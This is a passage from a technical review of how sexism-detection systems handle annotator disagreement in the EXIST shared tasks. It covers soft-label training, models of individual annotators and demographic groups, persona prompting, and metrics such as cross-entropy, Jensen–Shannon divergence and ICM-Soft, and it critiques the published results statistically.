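The softmax over vote counts, unlike the vote share, can be read as the probability that a post is truly sexist. This reading assumes that every post has one correct label, both labels are equally likely beforehand, and each annotator is independently right 73% of the time. Under these assumptions, more votes in the same proportion should make the target more certain, and a 4–2 vote gives 0.88 where a 2–1 vote gives 0.73. The assumptions are a poor fit when annotators disagree because they hold different views. The softmax over shares has no such interpretation, and even when the vote is unanimous, it assigns about a quarter of the probability to the label that no annotator chose.

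### How precise six votes are

The share of annotators who call a post sexist is only an estimate of the share of people who would. If the true share is *p* and the *n* annotators are a random sample, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5.

| Annotators | Possible values of the share | Standard error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.20 |
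| 12 | 13 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 26 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.05 |

If people are evenly divided about a post, a panel of six splits 3–3 only 31% of the time, and at least five of the six agree 22% of the time. When a panel votes 4–2, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all people who would vote with the four runs from about 30% to 90%.

Each EXIST video had two annotators, so the share who called it sexist can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If two thirds of people would call a video sexist, there is a 44% chance that its share is 1, a 44% chance that it is 0.5 and an 11% chance that it is 0. Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) report that only 16 of the 2,524 training videos have no majority label. A member of the research team settled disagreements between annotators, so this low count doesn't mean that the pairs nearly always agreed.

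Random errors in single labels can average out in training, because a model that sees many similar posts can learn their average share of "sexist" votes even if each post had only two votes. But the errors in EXIST are not fully independent, because each panel labelled a whole block of tweets. The variation between individuals in the data from Mohammadi and colleagues implies that differences in strictness alone make the average rate of "sexist" votes vary by about six percentage points from panel to panel. A strict panel raises the soft labels throughout its block, so averaging this out takes many blocks as well as many tweets.

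### What the shares leave out

Suppose all three women on a panel call a post sexist and none of the three men do. On another post, two of the women and one of the men vote "sexist". Both posts have a soft label of 0.5, although only the first vote splits along gender lines.

The first post is still weak evidence that women and men see it differently, because 2 of the 20 possible ways to tie split the annotators exactly by gender. Among the 856 tied tweets in the EXIST training set, chance would produce about 86 such splits, give or take nine.

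Counting perfect gender splits across many posts can reveal a widespread gap between women's and men's judgments, but easily misses a gap that affects few posts. In the earlier example, 70% of women and 40% of men would call a post sexist. Of the ties on such posts, 24% would divide perfectly by gender. If all 856 ties came from posts like this, about 202 would be perfect splits. If only a tenth of the ties did, about 97 would be, which is hard to distinguish from the 86 expected by chance.

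The tied tweets are not independent either, because each panel labels about seven of them. If the three women on a panel happen to be stricter than the three men, several of those seven may split by gender. To allow for this, a researcher could swap the woman and the man within randomly chosen age bands of each panel, keep each swap for all of that panel's tweets, and recount the gender splits, repeating the process several thousand times. If the real count is higher than nearly all of these recounts, gender probably contributes to the splits.

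Soft labels for the type of sexism also don't show which types the same annotator combined.

### Results in EXIST 2025 and 2026

Most EXIST teams still predict single labels. For the yes-or-no question on tweets in 2025, Plaza and colleagues received single-label predictions from 87 teams and predicted shares from 30. They rank predicted shares by ICM-Soft, a score explained below, and also publish a normalised version in which a perfect match scores 1. The best normalised scores were 0.67 for the yes-or-no question, 0.46 for intention and 0.44 for type. Only 36 of the 54 submissions on intention beat a baseline that labels every tweet "not sexist".

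Nowakowski and colleagues came first on all three questions. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and gave it background information that an AI agent found by searching the web. Switching from majority labels to vote shares raised their normalised ICM-Soft by 0.02 and the corresponding score for single labels by 0.01.

The soft version could also train on the tied tweets, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. The 1-point gain in the single-label score may not be real, because that score ranged from 0.780 to 0.788 on the test tweets when the team trained the final model three times from different random starting points. The soft score ranged only from 0.666 to 0.670 across those runs, which makes the 2-point gain more convincing.

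Random variation was larger in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*. The team also trained on vote shares with KL divergence, and came first on the type of sexism in memes and fourth on the other two questions. Two runs that differed only in their random starting point were 3 points apart on intention and 2 on type. The paper includes no version trained on majority labels, so it is unclear how much the soft labels contributed to the high ranks.

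Munisamy and colleagues compared losses using the same model each time. They predicted the intention of memes from the text alone and tested on 598 memes held out from the training set.

| Loss | Normalised ICM-Soft | Normalised ICM (single labels) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on majority labels | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0.348 |
| KL divergence on vote shares | 0.312 | 0.310 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.315 | 0.321 | 0.354 |

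Training on vote shares more than doubled the soft score. In the single-label evaluation, vote shares also did better on ICM, and hard labels did better only on F1, although Munisamy and colleagues conclude that hard labels are better for single-label accuracy. The F1 difference may be due to class weights, which made the rare answer "judgemental" count more in the cross-entropy loss but not in the KL loss. F1 here is an average over the three answers, so ignoring a rare one lowers the score a lot.

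The results come from one split of the data and one run per loss, but the 17-point gap is far larger than the differences between seeds reported above. The final system was still weak, scoring 0.323 on the official test set against 0.284 for a baseline that predicts the same average distribution for every meme.

Separating the effect of soft labels from that of extra data would require training the same model several times each on majority labels, vote shares without the tied posts, and vote shares with them. None of these EXIST papers reports such an experiment, but a controlled comparison on Arabic comments, described below, is relevant to the same question.

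Comparisons between teams are less informative because their models differ in many ways. They do show that training on vote shares doesn't guarantee a high ICM-Soft. For the yes-or-no question on tweets in 2025, four teams had these results:

| Team | Training target | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Normalised ICM-Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtado and Tarrasó (2025), in *Dandys-de-BERTganim at EXIST 2025* | Vote shares, KL divergence | 0.80 | 0.605 |
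| Pan and colleagues, larger model | Vote shares, squared error | 0.81 | 0.502 |
| Nowakowski and colleagues | Vote shares | 0.89 | 0.670 |
| Arampatzis and colleagues | Majority labels | 2.10 | 0.531 |

Judging by its baseline scores, EXIST measures cross-entropy in bits, so predicting 0.5 for every tweet would score 1.0. Arampatzis and colleagues mention soft labels in their title but trained on majority labels for this question. Their system predicted vote shares less accurately than a constant 0.5 would, although its F1 of 0.743 was close to Hurtado and Tarrasó's 0.755. On ICM-Soft, however, it beat the system of Pan and colleagues, who had trained on the vote shares.

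Nowakowski and colleagues may have a higher cross-entropy than two lower-ranked teams because they rounded their predictions to the nearest sixth. Rounding turns a 5% chance of a "sexist" vote into zero, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily if even one annotator votes that way. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (Magnossão de Paula, Rizzi and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar adjustment in an earlier edition, moving each prediction to the nearest distribution that six votes could produce. Cross-entropy rose from 1.36 to 1.64 and ICM-Soft fell from 0.73 to 0.68. A prediction is an expected share, so it need not be a multiple of one sixth. Even before the adjustment, this system had a worse cross-entropy than a constant prediction of 0.5, although it was trained on vote shares.

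Soft-label training clearly failed for Hurtado and Tarrasó on the type of sexism, where their normalised ICM-Soft was only 0.037, slightly worse than calling every tweet "not sexist". They came second among the teams on intention, and their single-label system came tenth on type. The soft version may have failed on type because they trained it with KL divergence on "distributional" labels. If they made the shares for the different types sum to one, the model could not have learned that most of a panel had chosen two types at once. The AI Wizards team avoided this problem by calculating a separate yes-or-no KL divergence for each type.

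Pan and colleagues had the best soft scores in 2025 for classifying memes by intention and type, but only four teams competed on each task. Their video system did worse than the "not sexist" baseline on the yes-or-no question. That result is weak evidence about soft labels because the software failed to read many of the test videos and automatically labelled them "not sexist".

Chaviaras and colleagues trained a regression model to predict vote shares for the 2026 memes, but they left out memes without a majority label, which they regarded as noise. This removed 614 of the 3,984 training memes (15%) for the yes-or-no question. A regression model can use a 3–3 vote as a target of 0.5, so leaving these memes out gave it fewer examples of evenly divided opinion to learn from.

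## Models of individual annotators and demographic groups

A model trained on soft labels might predict that two thirds of annotators will call a post sexist, but not which ones. A perspectivist model predicts a separate label for each annotator or group. Developers can combine these predictions into a vote share or a majority label, or use only the predictions for people whose opinion they want. Some models learn from the posts each annotator has labelled, some from traits such as gender and age, and some from both.

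### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model with a separate output for each annotator. A shared BERT model converts each post into 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator, called a head, uses these numbers to predict that person's label. In training, only the heads of people who labelled a post affect the loss for that post, so annotators need not all label the same posts. For a new post, every head predicts a label, and the most common one is used as the predicted majority label.

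They tested the design on 27,665 Gab posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about 4,800 labels per person. They compared it with a model trained on majority labels, a complete separate model for each annotator, and a single layer with 18 outputs.

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | – | 21 min |
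| One model per annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 min |
| One layer, 18 outputs | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 23 min |
| One head per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 min |

The separate models did worst on majority labels, probably because each learned only from the posts its annotator had labelled. The heads did best, two points ahead of the model trained on majority labels. Part of this lead may come from the majority-label model flagging too many posts as hateful. Dividing recall by precision shows that it flagged about 40% more posts than the annotators' majorities had, while the heads flagged about as many as the majorities had. A stricter threshold for the majority-label model might have closed some of the gap.

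The spread of the heads' predictions also matched the annotators' disagreement better than the majority-label model's confidence did. However, Davani and colleagues report that a single model trained to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so the heads are most useful when a developer needs to know who disagrees.

Each head needs many labels from its annotator. In a dataset of Reddit comments labelled for six emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and some had no positive example of an emotion. The heads outperformed the majority-label model on only two of the six emotions. With those 29 annotators excluded, the heads did better on four, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

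EXIST annotators labelled about 57 tweets each, so a model with one head per annotator would train each head on about 57 labels. The organisers also count the annotators of the training, development and test tweets separately, which suggests that different people labelled each set. If so, a model trained this way has no heads for the test annotators. The design suits datasets in which a few people label everything, such as the Arabic comments discussed below.

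### One model per cohort

A model of a group of annotators has more votes to learn from than a model of one annotator. In *Combining Transformer Based Language Models with Socio-demographic Information for Improving Sexism Detection*, Pedrosa-Marín, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and Plaza (2023) trained six models for each language of EXIST, one for each combination of gender and age band. One annotator from each of these groups labelled each tweet, so each model was trained on every tweet, with one vote per tweet. For comparison, they also trained a single model per language on all six votes, repeating each tweet six times. To enlarge the training data, they translated the tweets in each language into the other.

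They tried several rules for combining the six models' outputs. The scores below are for the yes-or-no question on the development tweets. ICM-Soft is not normalised here, and a perfect match would score about 3.1.

| Method | Macro F1 | ICM-Soft |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all votes | 0.817 | 0.745 |
| Cohort models, mean probability | 0.813 | 0.736 |
| Cohort models, combined by gender | 0.813 | 0.785 |
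| Cohort models, combined by age | 0.814 | −1.574 |
| Cohort models, "cohort" rule | 0.816 | 0.850 |

Separate cohort models made no difference to F1, and their gain on ICM-Soft depends on the rule used to combine their outputs, although Pedrosa-Marín and colleagues conclude that these models improve classification. The last four rows of the table use the same models, but their ICM-Soft scores range from −1.574 to 0.850. The mean probability, which is the most natural estimate of the vote share, scored slightly below the single model. The highest-scoring rule uses each cohort's probability in some way, but the paper describes it too briefly to explain why it should do better than the mean.

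On the test tweets, the single model scored 0.678 and the team's third submission scored 0.247. That submission had a cross-entropy of 2.23, worse than predicting 0.5 for every tweet. The paper labels it the cohort rule in one table but the age rule, which had already failed in development, in the system description. Either the cohort rule lost its advantage on new tweets, or the team never submitted it.

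Pedrosa-Marín and colleagues cite small training sets as a limitation, since each cohort model is trained on a sixth of the votes. The average differences between EXIST cohorts are so small that modelling them separately may bring little benefit. Averaging several models also tends to improve predictions however the models differ, so to show that the cohorts matter, a researcher would have to compare the cohort models with six models trained on random sixths of each panel's votes.

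### Demographics as part of the input

A single model can learn from every annotator if its input describes the annotator. Tahaei and Bergler (2024) copied each EXIST tweet six times, once per annotator, and added that annotator's traits at the end, such as "female, GenX, Hispano or Latino, Bachelor's degree". ("GenX" here means ages 18 to 22, although it normally means people born between about 1965 and 1980.) The target for all six copies was the panel's majority label. The table gives F1 scores on the development tweets.

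| Input | Sexist or not | Author's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Traits passed separately to the classifier | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Age and gender added as text | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Age, gender, education and ethnicity added as text | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the annotator's own labels | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Tahaei and Bergler attribute the rise from 0.78 to 0.83 to the demographic information. But it is unclear why one annotator's traits should help predict the majority label of a panel of six.

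Age and gender can't help predict the majority label, because every tweet appears once with each of the six combinations of age and gender, and all six copies have the same target. Adding age and gender still coincided with a gain of three points, so something else must have produced the gain.

All the versions with traits also differed from the baseline in two other ways that could explain the difference in results. They used cleaned-up tweets, with special tokens for links, user names, languages and emojis, while the baseline used the original text. They were also trained on each tweet six times as often. The published results include no model trained on six copies of each cleaned-up tweet without traits.

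Education and ethnicity vary from panel to panel, so a model might learn, for example, that a particular mix of traits indicates a strict panel. This would not help on the development tweets if other people labelled them. Ethnicity also hints at the tweet's language, but the model can already see that. The remaining two-point gain could be chance, as the paper gives only one score per version.

The version that reached 0.84 also received the annotator's answers, even for the tweets used to test it. Annotators of the English tweets agreed with their panel's majority about 85% of the time, so copying the supplied answer would have been right about as often as the whole system. New posts have no such answers, so this version couldn't classify them.

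Tahaei and Bergler (2025) predicted each annotator's label. Their Annotation-Wise Attention Network (AWAN) uses an annotator's gender, age and ethnicity to weight each word of a tweet. A shared classifier then predicts a label from each of the six annotators' weighted versions, and the most common prediction is taken as the predicted majority label. Averaged over five runs, AWAN scored 0.83 on the majority labels, compared with 0.80 for the same language model trained on majority labels alone.

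| Panel vote | Tweets | F1, majority labels only | F1, AWAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 366 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 5–1 | 260 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 4–2 | 308 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

AWAN helped most on the 4–2 tweets, where recall rose from 49% to 60% and precision fell only from 74% to 72%.

These gains may come from training on six votes instead of one label. Tahaei and Bergler also trained a model with six heads, one for each position on the panel, and no demographic input. It predicted individual votes as well as AWAN did, with an F1 of 0.75. They conclude that the improvement comes from the multiple labels "rather than the demographics alone". However, they don't report how well this model predicted the majority label, which is the score AWAN's advantage is based on.

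The comparison on individual votes may unfairly favour the six heads. If the dataset lists every panel in the same order of gender and age, each head learns from the votes of one cohort, so the model without demographics still gets information about both traits. Shuffling the order of each panel before training would remove this information.

AWAN's encoding of ethnicity may also limit its performance. The model numbers the eight categories and multiplies the number by learned weights, so category 8 shifts the attention scores eight times as far as category 1, even though the numbering is arbitrary. A separate yes-or-no input for each category would avoid imposing an order.

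### A group's average and its members

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behavior from a group average. Suppose 60% of women and 54% of men call a post sexist. The best guess for any annotator of either gender is "sexist", so knowing the annotator's gender doesn't change the prediction. Even if the figures are 70% and 40%, in a pool with equal numbers of women and men, a guess based on gender is right only 65% of the time, compared with 55% for guessing "sexist" for everyone.

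Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership improves predictions for individuals. They started with a model that had one head per annotator and inserted an extra layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, between the language model and the heads. As a control, they randomly shuffled annotators between groups while keeping the group sizes the same. They used 22,360 social media comments that 5,002 people in the United States had rated for toxicity. The table shows macro F1 on individual labels.

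| Annotators | Heads only | With group layers | With random group layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

None of the differences is significant. For the youngest group, an age layer appears to add a point to the score, but so does a control layer for a random set of people, so the gain can't be due to age.

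The experiment tests whether group membership adds information beyond a person's own labels, which may already reflect the influence of their age or gender. But each annotator had only about 22 labels, and a group average should be most useful when there is so little data on the individual. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the usefulness of demographics than it would be with thousands of labels per person.

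Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one trait at a time and used a broad notion of toxicity. They expect group layers to help more with posts about the groups being modeled, such as posts about women. Tahaei and Bergler suggest that AWAN succeeded because it combines several traits, but they didn't run the random control that would test this.

### Known annotators and new ones

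In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, the same group (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested combined traits with a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The five datasets contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, all in the United States. One version of the model received only the text, while the others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times.

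For new texts rated by people in the training data, demographic traits improved the predictions a little and rater ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using ID numbers alone. For new raters, neither gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone. An ID number should be useless for a rater the model has not seen, but traits should still help if the model has learned how women or older people tend to rate.

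To find out why traits helped only with familiar raters, the researchers compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who shared a common one. Nearly all the improvement was for raters with unique combinations. The model had apparently used the traits to identify these individuals and learned how each one rates.

Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) counted 266 different combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and country among the 725 training annotators in EXIST, an average of fewer than three people per combination. A researcher who tests a demographic model on new tweets labelled by the same annotators could easily mistake its recognition of individuals for knowledge about groups. Keeping every test annotator out of the training data prevents this.

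Not all the evidence agrees. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding annotators' traits improved predictions, but adding their identifying numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that models of known annotators are useful for texts where people disagreed, because the version with identifying numbers came closest to the actual spread of ratings.

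### Juries of predicted annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses predictions for individual annotators to let a developer choose whose views count. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, usually of twelve people, by traits such as gender, for example six women and six men. The system randomly picks annotators with those traits from the training data, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages their ratings. It repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up and returns the median result. It also reports how often the juries reached different verdicts and can find the smallest change to the make-up that would reverse the decision.

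The prediction model works like a film recommender. It learns one set of numbers for each annotator and one for each demographic group, and combines them with a language model's representation of the comment. The group numbers help when an annotator has rated few comments, and the individual numbers let the model learn where that annotator differs from the group. A jury seat reserved for a woman therefore goes to a particular woman from the dataset, which avoids assuming that all women think alike.

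Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Orlikowski and colleagues later took their sample from the same collection. The model's average error for individual jurors was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. Its error for the combined ratings was also lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.41.

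The improved accuracy for individuals doesn't show how much the model has learned about people's views. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed personal correction to a standard model's score made predictions for individuals far more accurate. Such a correction captures only how strict a person is. If the jury model had learned only strictness, every jury would rank comments in the same order, and replacing men with women would only move the threshold. Comparing the jury model with a standard model plus personal corrections would show how much it has learned beyond strictness.

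It is also unclear how much the demographic part contributes. According to the two papers by Orlikowski and colleagues, Gordon and colleagues found that the full model did better than one based on groups alone, but didn't test one based on individuals alone.

Taking the median of many juries limits the effect on the verdict when the model misjudges a few jurors, but not when it misjudges most of them in the same direction. If it underestimates how offensive women find a certain kind of joke, a jury of twelve women will reproduce the error. Filling a jury seat also requires enough real annotators with the chosen traits. EXIST could fill a jury of women over 46 but not one of Black women in the United States, because few or none of them annotated its training data.

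### Clusters of annotators who label alike

Developers can also group annotators by how they label rather than by demographics, which gives each model output more training data than a single annotator could provide. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per cluster. It reports better results than models trained on majority labels or on each annotator separately, with less computation than training separate models requires.

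For sexism, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) used the three clusters of EXIST annotators described above, which range from lenient to strict. They fine-tuned a copy of a language model for each cluster and took the majority of the three answers as the team's label. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini on 342 English tweets from six panels that were not in the training data. "Cluster F1" measures how well each model matches its own cluster, and "team F1" measures how well the team's label matches the panel's majority.

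| Training | Strictest model's "sexist" rate | Most lenient model's "sexist" rate | Cluster F1 | Team F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (target) | 63.5% | 21.5% | – | – |
| None | 14–15% | 14–15% | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| Cluster labels, plus some shared labels | 64.6% | 21.4% | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| Then preferences on disputed tweets | 95.3% | 1.5% | 60.9 | 85.8 |
| Then preferences on disputed and agreed tweets | 55.0% | 22.8% | 81.0 | 88.8 |

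Fine-tuning on labels reproduced the clusters' rates almost exactly. The researchers then trained each model to prefer its own cluster's answer on tweets where the clusters disagreed. The lenient cluster usually answers "not sexist" on these tweets, so its model learned to give that answer to nearly everything, while the strict model did the opposite. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed corrected most of this. The problem barely showed in the team score because the two extreme models cancelled each other out and the middle one decided the vote.

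The same pattern appeared in Spanish and with another language model, Qwen3-8B. A model trained to represent a group will exaggerate how much the group differs from others if its training examples are chosen only because the group disagrees with others about them.

The highest team F1, 89.9, came from another method. Each model answered every tweet eight times, and the researchers retrained it on the answers that earned a high enough reward:

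R = (1 − α) × (1 if the answer matches the model's own cluster) + α × (1 if the team's answer matches the panel's majority)

They kept answers with R of at least 0.5 and concluded that a small team weight, α = 0.17, works best. With that weight, R is at least 0.83 for an answer that matches the cluster and at most 0.17 for any other answer. The rule therefore keeps exactly the answers that match the cluster, as it would with α = 0. The team reward can't affect the selection until α reaches 0.5, so the 0.4-point difference in accuracy between α = 0 and α = 0.17 must be due to chance.

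The comparison also lacks a single model fine-tuned on majority labels, so it doesn't show that three models are better than one. Much of the large gain from fine-tuning may come from learning EXIST's definition of "sexist". The prompt's only question was whether a tweet "contains sexism", while annotators following the guidelines also counted tweets that report or criticise it. This could explain why the model without fine-tuning labelled so few tweets sexist.

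The clusters differ mostly in strictness. Of the three features that define them, one is the annotator's rate of "sexist" answers and another can be calculated from it. A single model that predicts vote shares could imitate three levels of strictness with three thresholds. Separate models are worthwhile only if the clusters also disagree about which tweets are more sexist, and this is hard to determine from the data. Only 30% of the English tweets had annotators from all three clusters, and the "majority" label for the strictest or most lenient cluster often came from one person.

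### Language models prompted with a persona

Persona prompting needs no training. A developer tells a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 50-year-old Spanish woman with a university degree, and treats the answer as the label she would give.

Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tried this on 326 English and 366 Spanish tweets from EXIST. The personas specified gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Each model answered six times per tweet, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the human label. The table shows accuracy.

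| Model | English, no persona | English, persona | Spanish, no persona | Spanish, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Personas made little difference. One percentage point in this test is three or four tweets, and the only notable change was a six-point fall, about 22 tweets, for the larger Llama model in Spanish. The test is also a poor measure of personas because it scores them against a single label per tweet. A persona that perfectly imitated older men would lose points whenever older men disagreed with the majority.

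Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues more fairly compared personas with the human groups they were supposed to represent. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B to classify 7,958 EXIST tweets six times each, under personas that matched the panels by gender, by age, by both, or by both and country. They then correlated each persona group's share of "yes" answers with the human group's share. For each group, the table shows the most successful persona type and a neutral prompt that mentions no traits.

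| Human group | Llama, best persona | Llama, neutral | Gemini, best persona | Gemini, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.506 | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Men | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.542 | 0.543 |
| 18–22 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.473 | 0.497 |
| 23–45 | 0.475 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 0.517 |
| 46+ | 0.427 | 0.495 | 0.464 | 0.513 |

The neutral prompt matched every group at least as well as the best persona did. Part of its advantage is statistical, since its score averages six answers per tweet, while a gender group's score averages three and an age group's averages two. In the comparison with the whole panel, where both kinds of prompt had six answers, Llama still did better with the neutral prompt (0.587 against 0.555), but Gemini did slightly better with gender personas (0.623 against 0.610).

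The wording of the prompt mattered more than most of the traits. For Llama personas given a gender, age and country, the correlation with the whole panel was 0.555 with one prompt template and 0.357 with another. A researcher who tried only the second template might have wrongly attributed the lower correlation to the traits.

These results don't show whether a model told to be a woman predicts women's votes better than one told to be a man. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compare each persona only with annotators of the same gender, so a persona could score well because women and men mostly agree. It is also hard for personas to improve predictions on EXIST, because women and men on its panels give such similar labels on average that an ideal pair of personas would answer almost identically. Any stereotype a model adds would lower its score.

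Describing labelling behaviour instead of demographics helped a little. In their 2026 paper, Mohammadi and colleagues described each of the three clusters to copies of GPT-4.1 mini that had not been fine-tuned. Team F1 rose from 64.7 to 68.3, still far below the 89.1 they reached by fine-tuning on the clusters' labels.

The models in these sexism experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Research from 2026 still points to mixed effects. The subtitle of *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) refers to cases where adding more attributes reduces agreement between models and people. The subtitle of *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) indicates that such prompts help some people and hurt others. A better model may simulate the person described in the prompt more consistently, but it can't recover information missing from the prompt, such as how strict a particular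 annotator is.

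## Scoring systems against the spread of votes

F1, the most common score for classifiers, counts right and wrong labels, so a system must first turn its forecast into a yes or a no, usually with a cutoff of 0.5. If four of six annotators call a tweet sexist, forecasts of 0.51, 0.67 and 0.99 all count as correct, although only 0.67 matches the vote. A forecast of 0.49 counts as an error, even though it is closer to the vote share than 0.99 is. EXIST drops ties from its hard evaluation, so a perfect forecast of 0.5 on a tweet that splits 3–3 gets no credit.

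Scoring a forecast of disagreement requires a measure of the distance between the predicted shares and the actual ones.

### Three distances on one post

Cross-entropy, the training loss defined above, can also score a forecast. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute errors, where p(*c*) is again the share of the panel that chose answer *c* and q(*c*) is the predicted share:

D(p, q) = Σ |p(*c*) − q(*c*)|

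For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Some competitions report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. The table shows scores for five forecasts for a post with a 4–2 vote for "sexist". Lower scores are better in every column.

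| Predicted share of "sexist" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.67 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Manhattan distance is the easiest to interpret and never exceeds 2. If four of six annotators choose a label, it gives predictions of 0.33 and 1.00 for that label the same score, although 0.33 favors the minority view and 1.00 rules out the two dissenting votes. Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes the 1.00 prediction more, but the penalty stays finite (at most 1 in bits).

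Cross-entropy becomes infinite if a system gives no probability to an answer that someone chose, so organisers have to replace zeros with a small number. Two EXIST baselines imply that this number is about 0.001. On the 2025 test tweets, assigning all probability to "not sexist" scored 4.61 bits, and assigning it all to "sexist" scored 5.36. Every vote contradicts exactly one of these baselines, so the two scores add up to the penalty for one contradicted vote, 9.97 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.001. With a floor of 0.01, the penalty would be 6.6 bits, and overconfident systems would score much better.

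Cross-entropy also assumes that the predicted shares sum to one. In the results that Plaza and colleagues published for 2025, two runs by one team scored 0.52 and 0.50. Both scores are below 0.55, which is the score of the annotators' own vote shares and the lowest a valid forecast can get. These runs most likely gave high probabilities to both answers at once.

When panels are small, some scores favor predictions that are more extreme than the true share of votes. Suppose 90% of people would call a post sexist, so a good system should predict 0.9. A panel of six will still often be unanimous. Averaged over possible panels, the Manhattan distance is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.9 but 0.20 for a prediction of 1.0. Jensen–Shannon divergence is lowest for a prediction of about 0.94, and cross-entropy is lowest at 0.9. Cross-entropy is the only one of the three that statisticians call "proper",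 meaning that an honest forecast does best on average.

### ICM and ICM-Soft

None of these distances accounts for how the labels relate to each other. EXIST's labels for intention form a hierarchy in which a post is sexist or not, and a sexist post is direct, reported or judgemental. Mistaking a direct post for a judgemental one is less serious than mistaking it for a non-sexist one, but F1 penalises both errors equally. EXIST therefore ranks systems by the Information Contrast Measure (ICM), which Enrique Amigó and Agustín Delgado published in 2022, and by an extension for vote shares called ICM-Soft.

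ICM is based on the idea that a rare label gives more information about a post than a common one. If a fraction P of posts has a label, the label's information content is −log₂ P. A label that applies to half the posts has one bit of information, and a label that applies to an eighth has three.

With vote shares, a post has each label to some degree. Plaza and colleagues therefore define the information content of label *c* at agreement level *v* by how many posts reach at least that level:

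I(*c*, *v*) = −log₂ P(share of votes for *c* ≥ *v*)

They estimate P from a normal curve instead of counting the posts directly. The curve for each label uses the mean and standard deviation of that label's vote shares. Suppose the shares for "sexist" have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.35. A share of 0.5 is then 0.14 standard deviations above the mean. The curve puts 44% of posts at or above that level, so the information content is 1.17 bits. A share of 1 is 1.57 standard deviations above the mean. The curve puts only 5.8% of posts at or above that level, so its information content is 4.11 bits.

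The score then compares the system's answer, s, with the annotators' votes, g:

ICM(s, g) = 2IC(s) + 2IC(g) − 3IC(s ∪ g)

IC is the information content of a set of labels. For a single label, it equals I. The union, s ∪ g, takes the higher of the two shares for each label. If s and g are identical, the union also equals g and the score is (2 + 2 − 3) × IC(g), or IC(g). If a system gives no answer, IC(s) is 0, the union equals g, and the score is −IC(g).

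The last column below applies the formula to the 4–2 post, using only the label "sexist".

| Share | Posts at or above it | Information content | Score if predicted for the 4–2 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.15 | −1.60 |
| 0.33 | 63% | 0.67 | −0.57 |
| 0.50 | 44% | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.67 | 27% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.83 | 14% | 2.87 | 0.93 |
| 1.00 | 6% | 4.11 | −0.31 |

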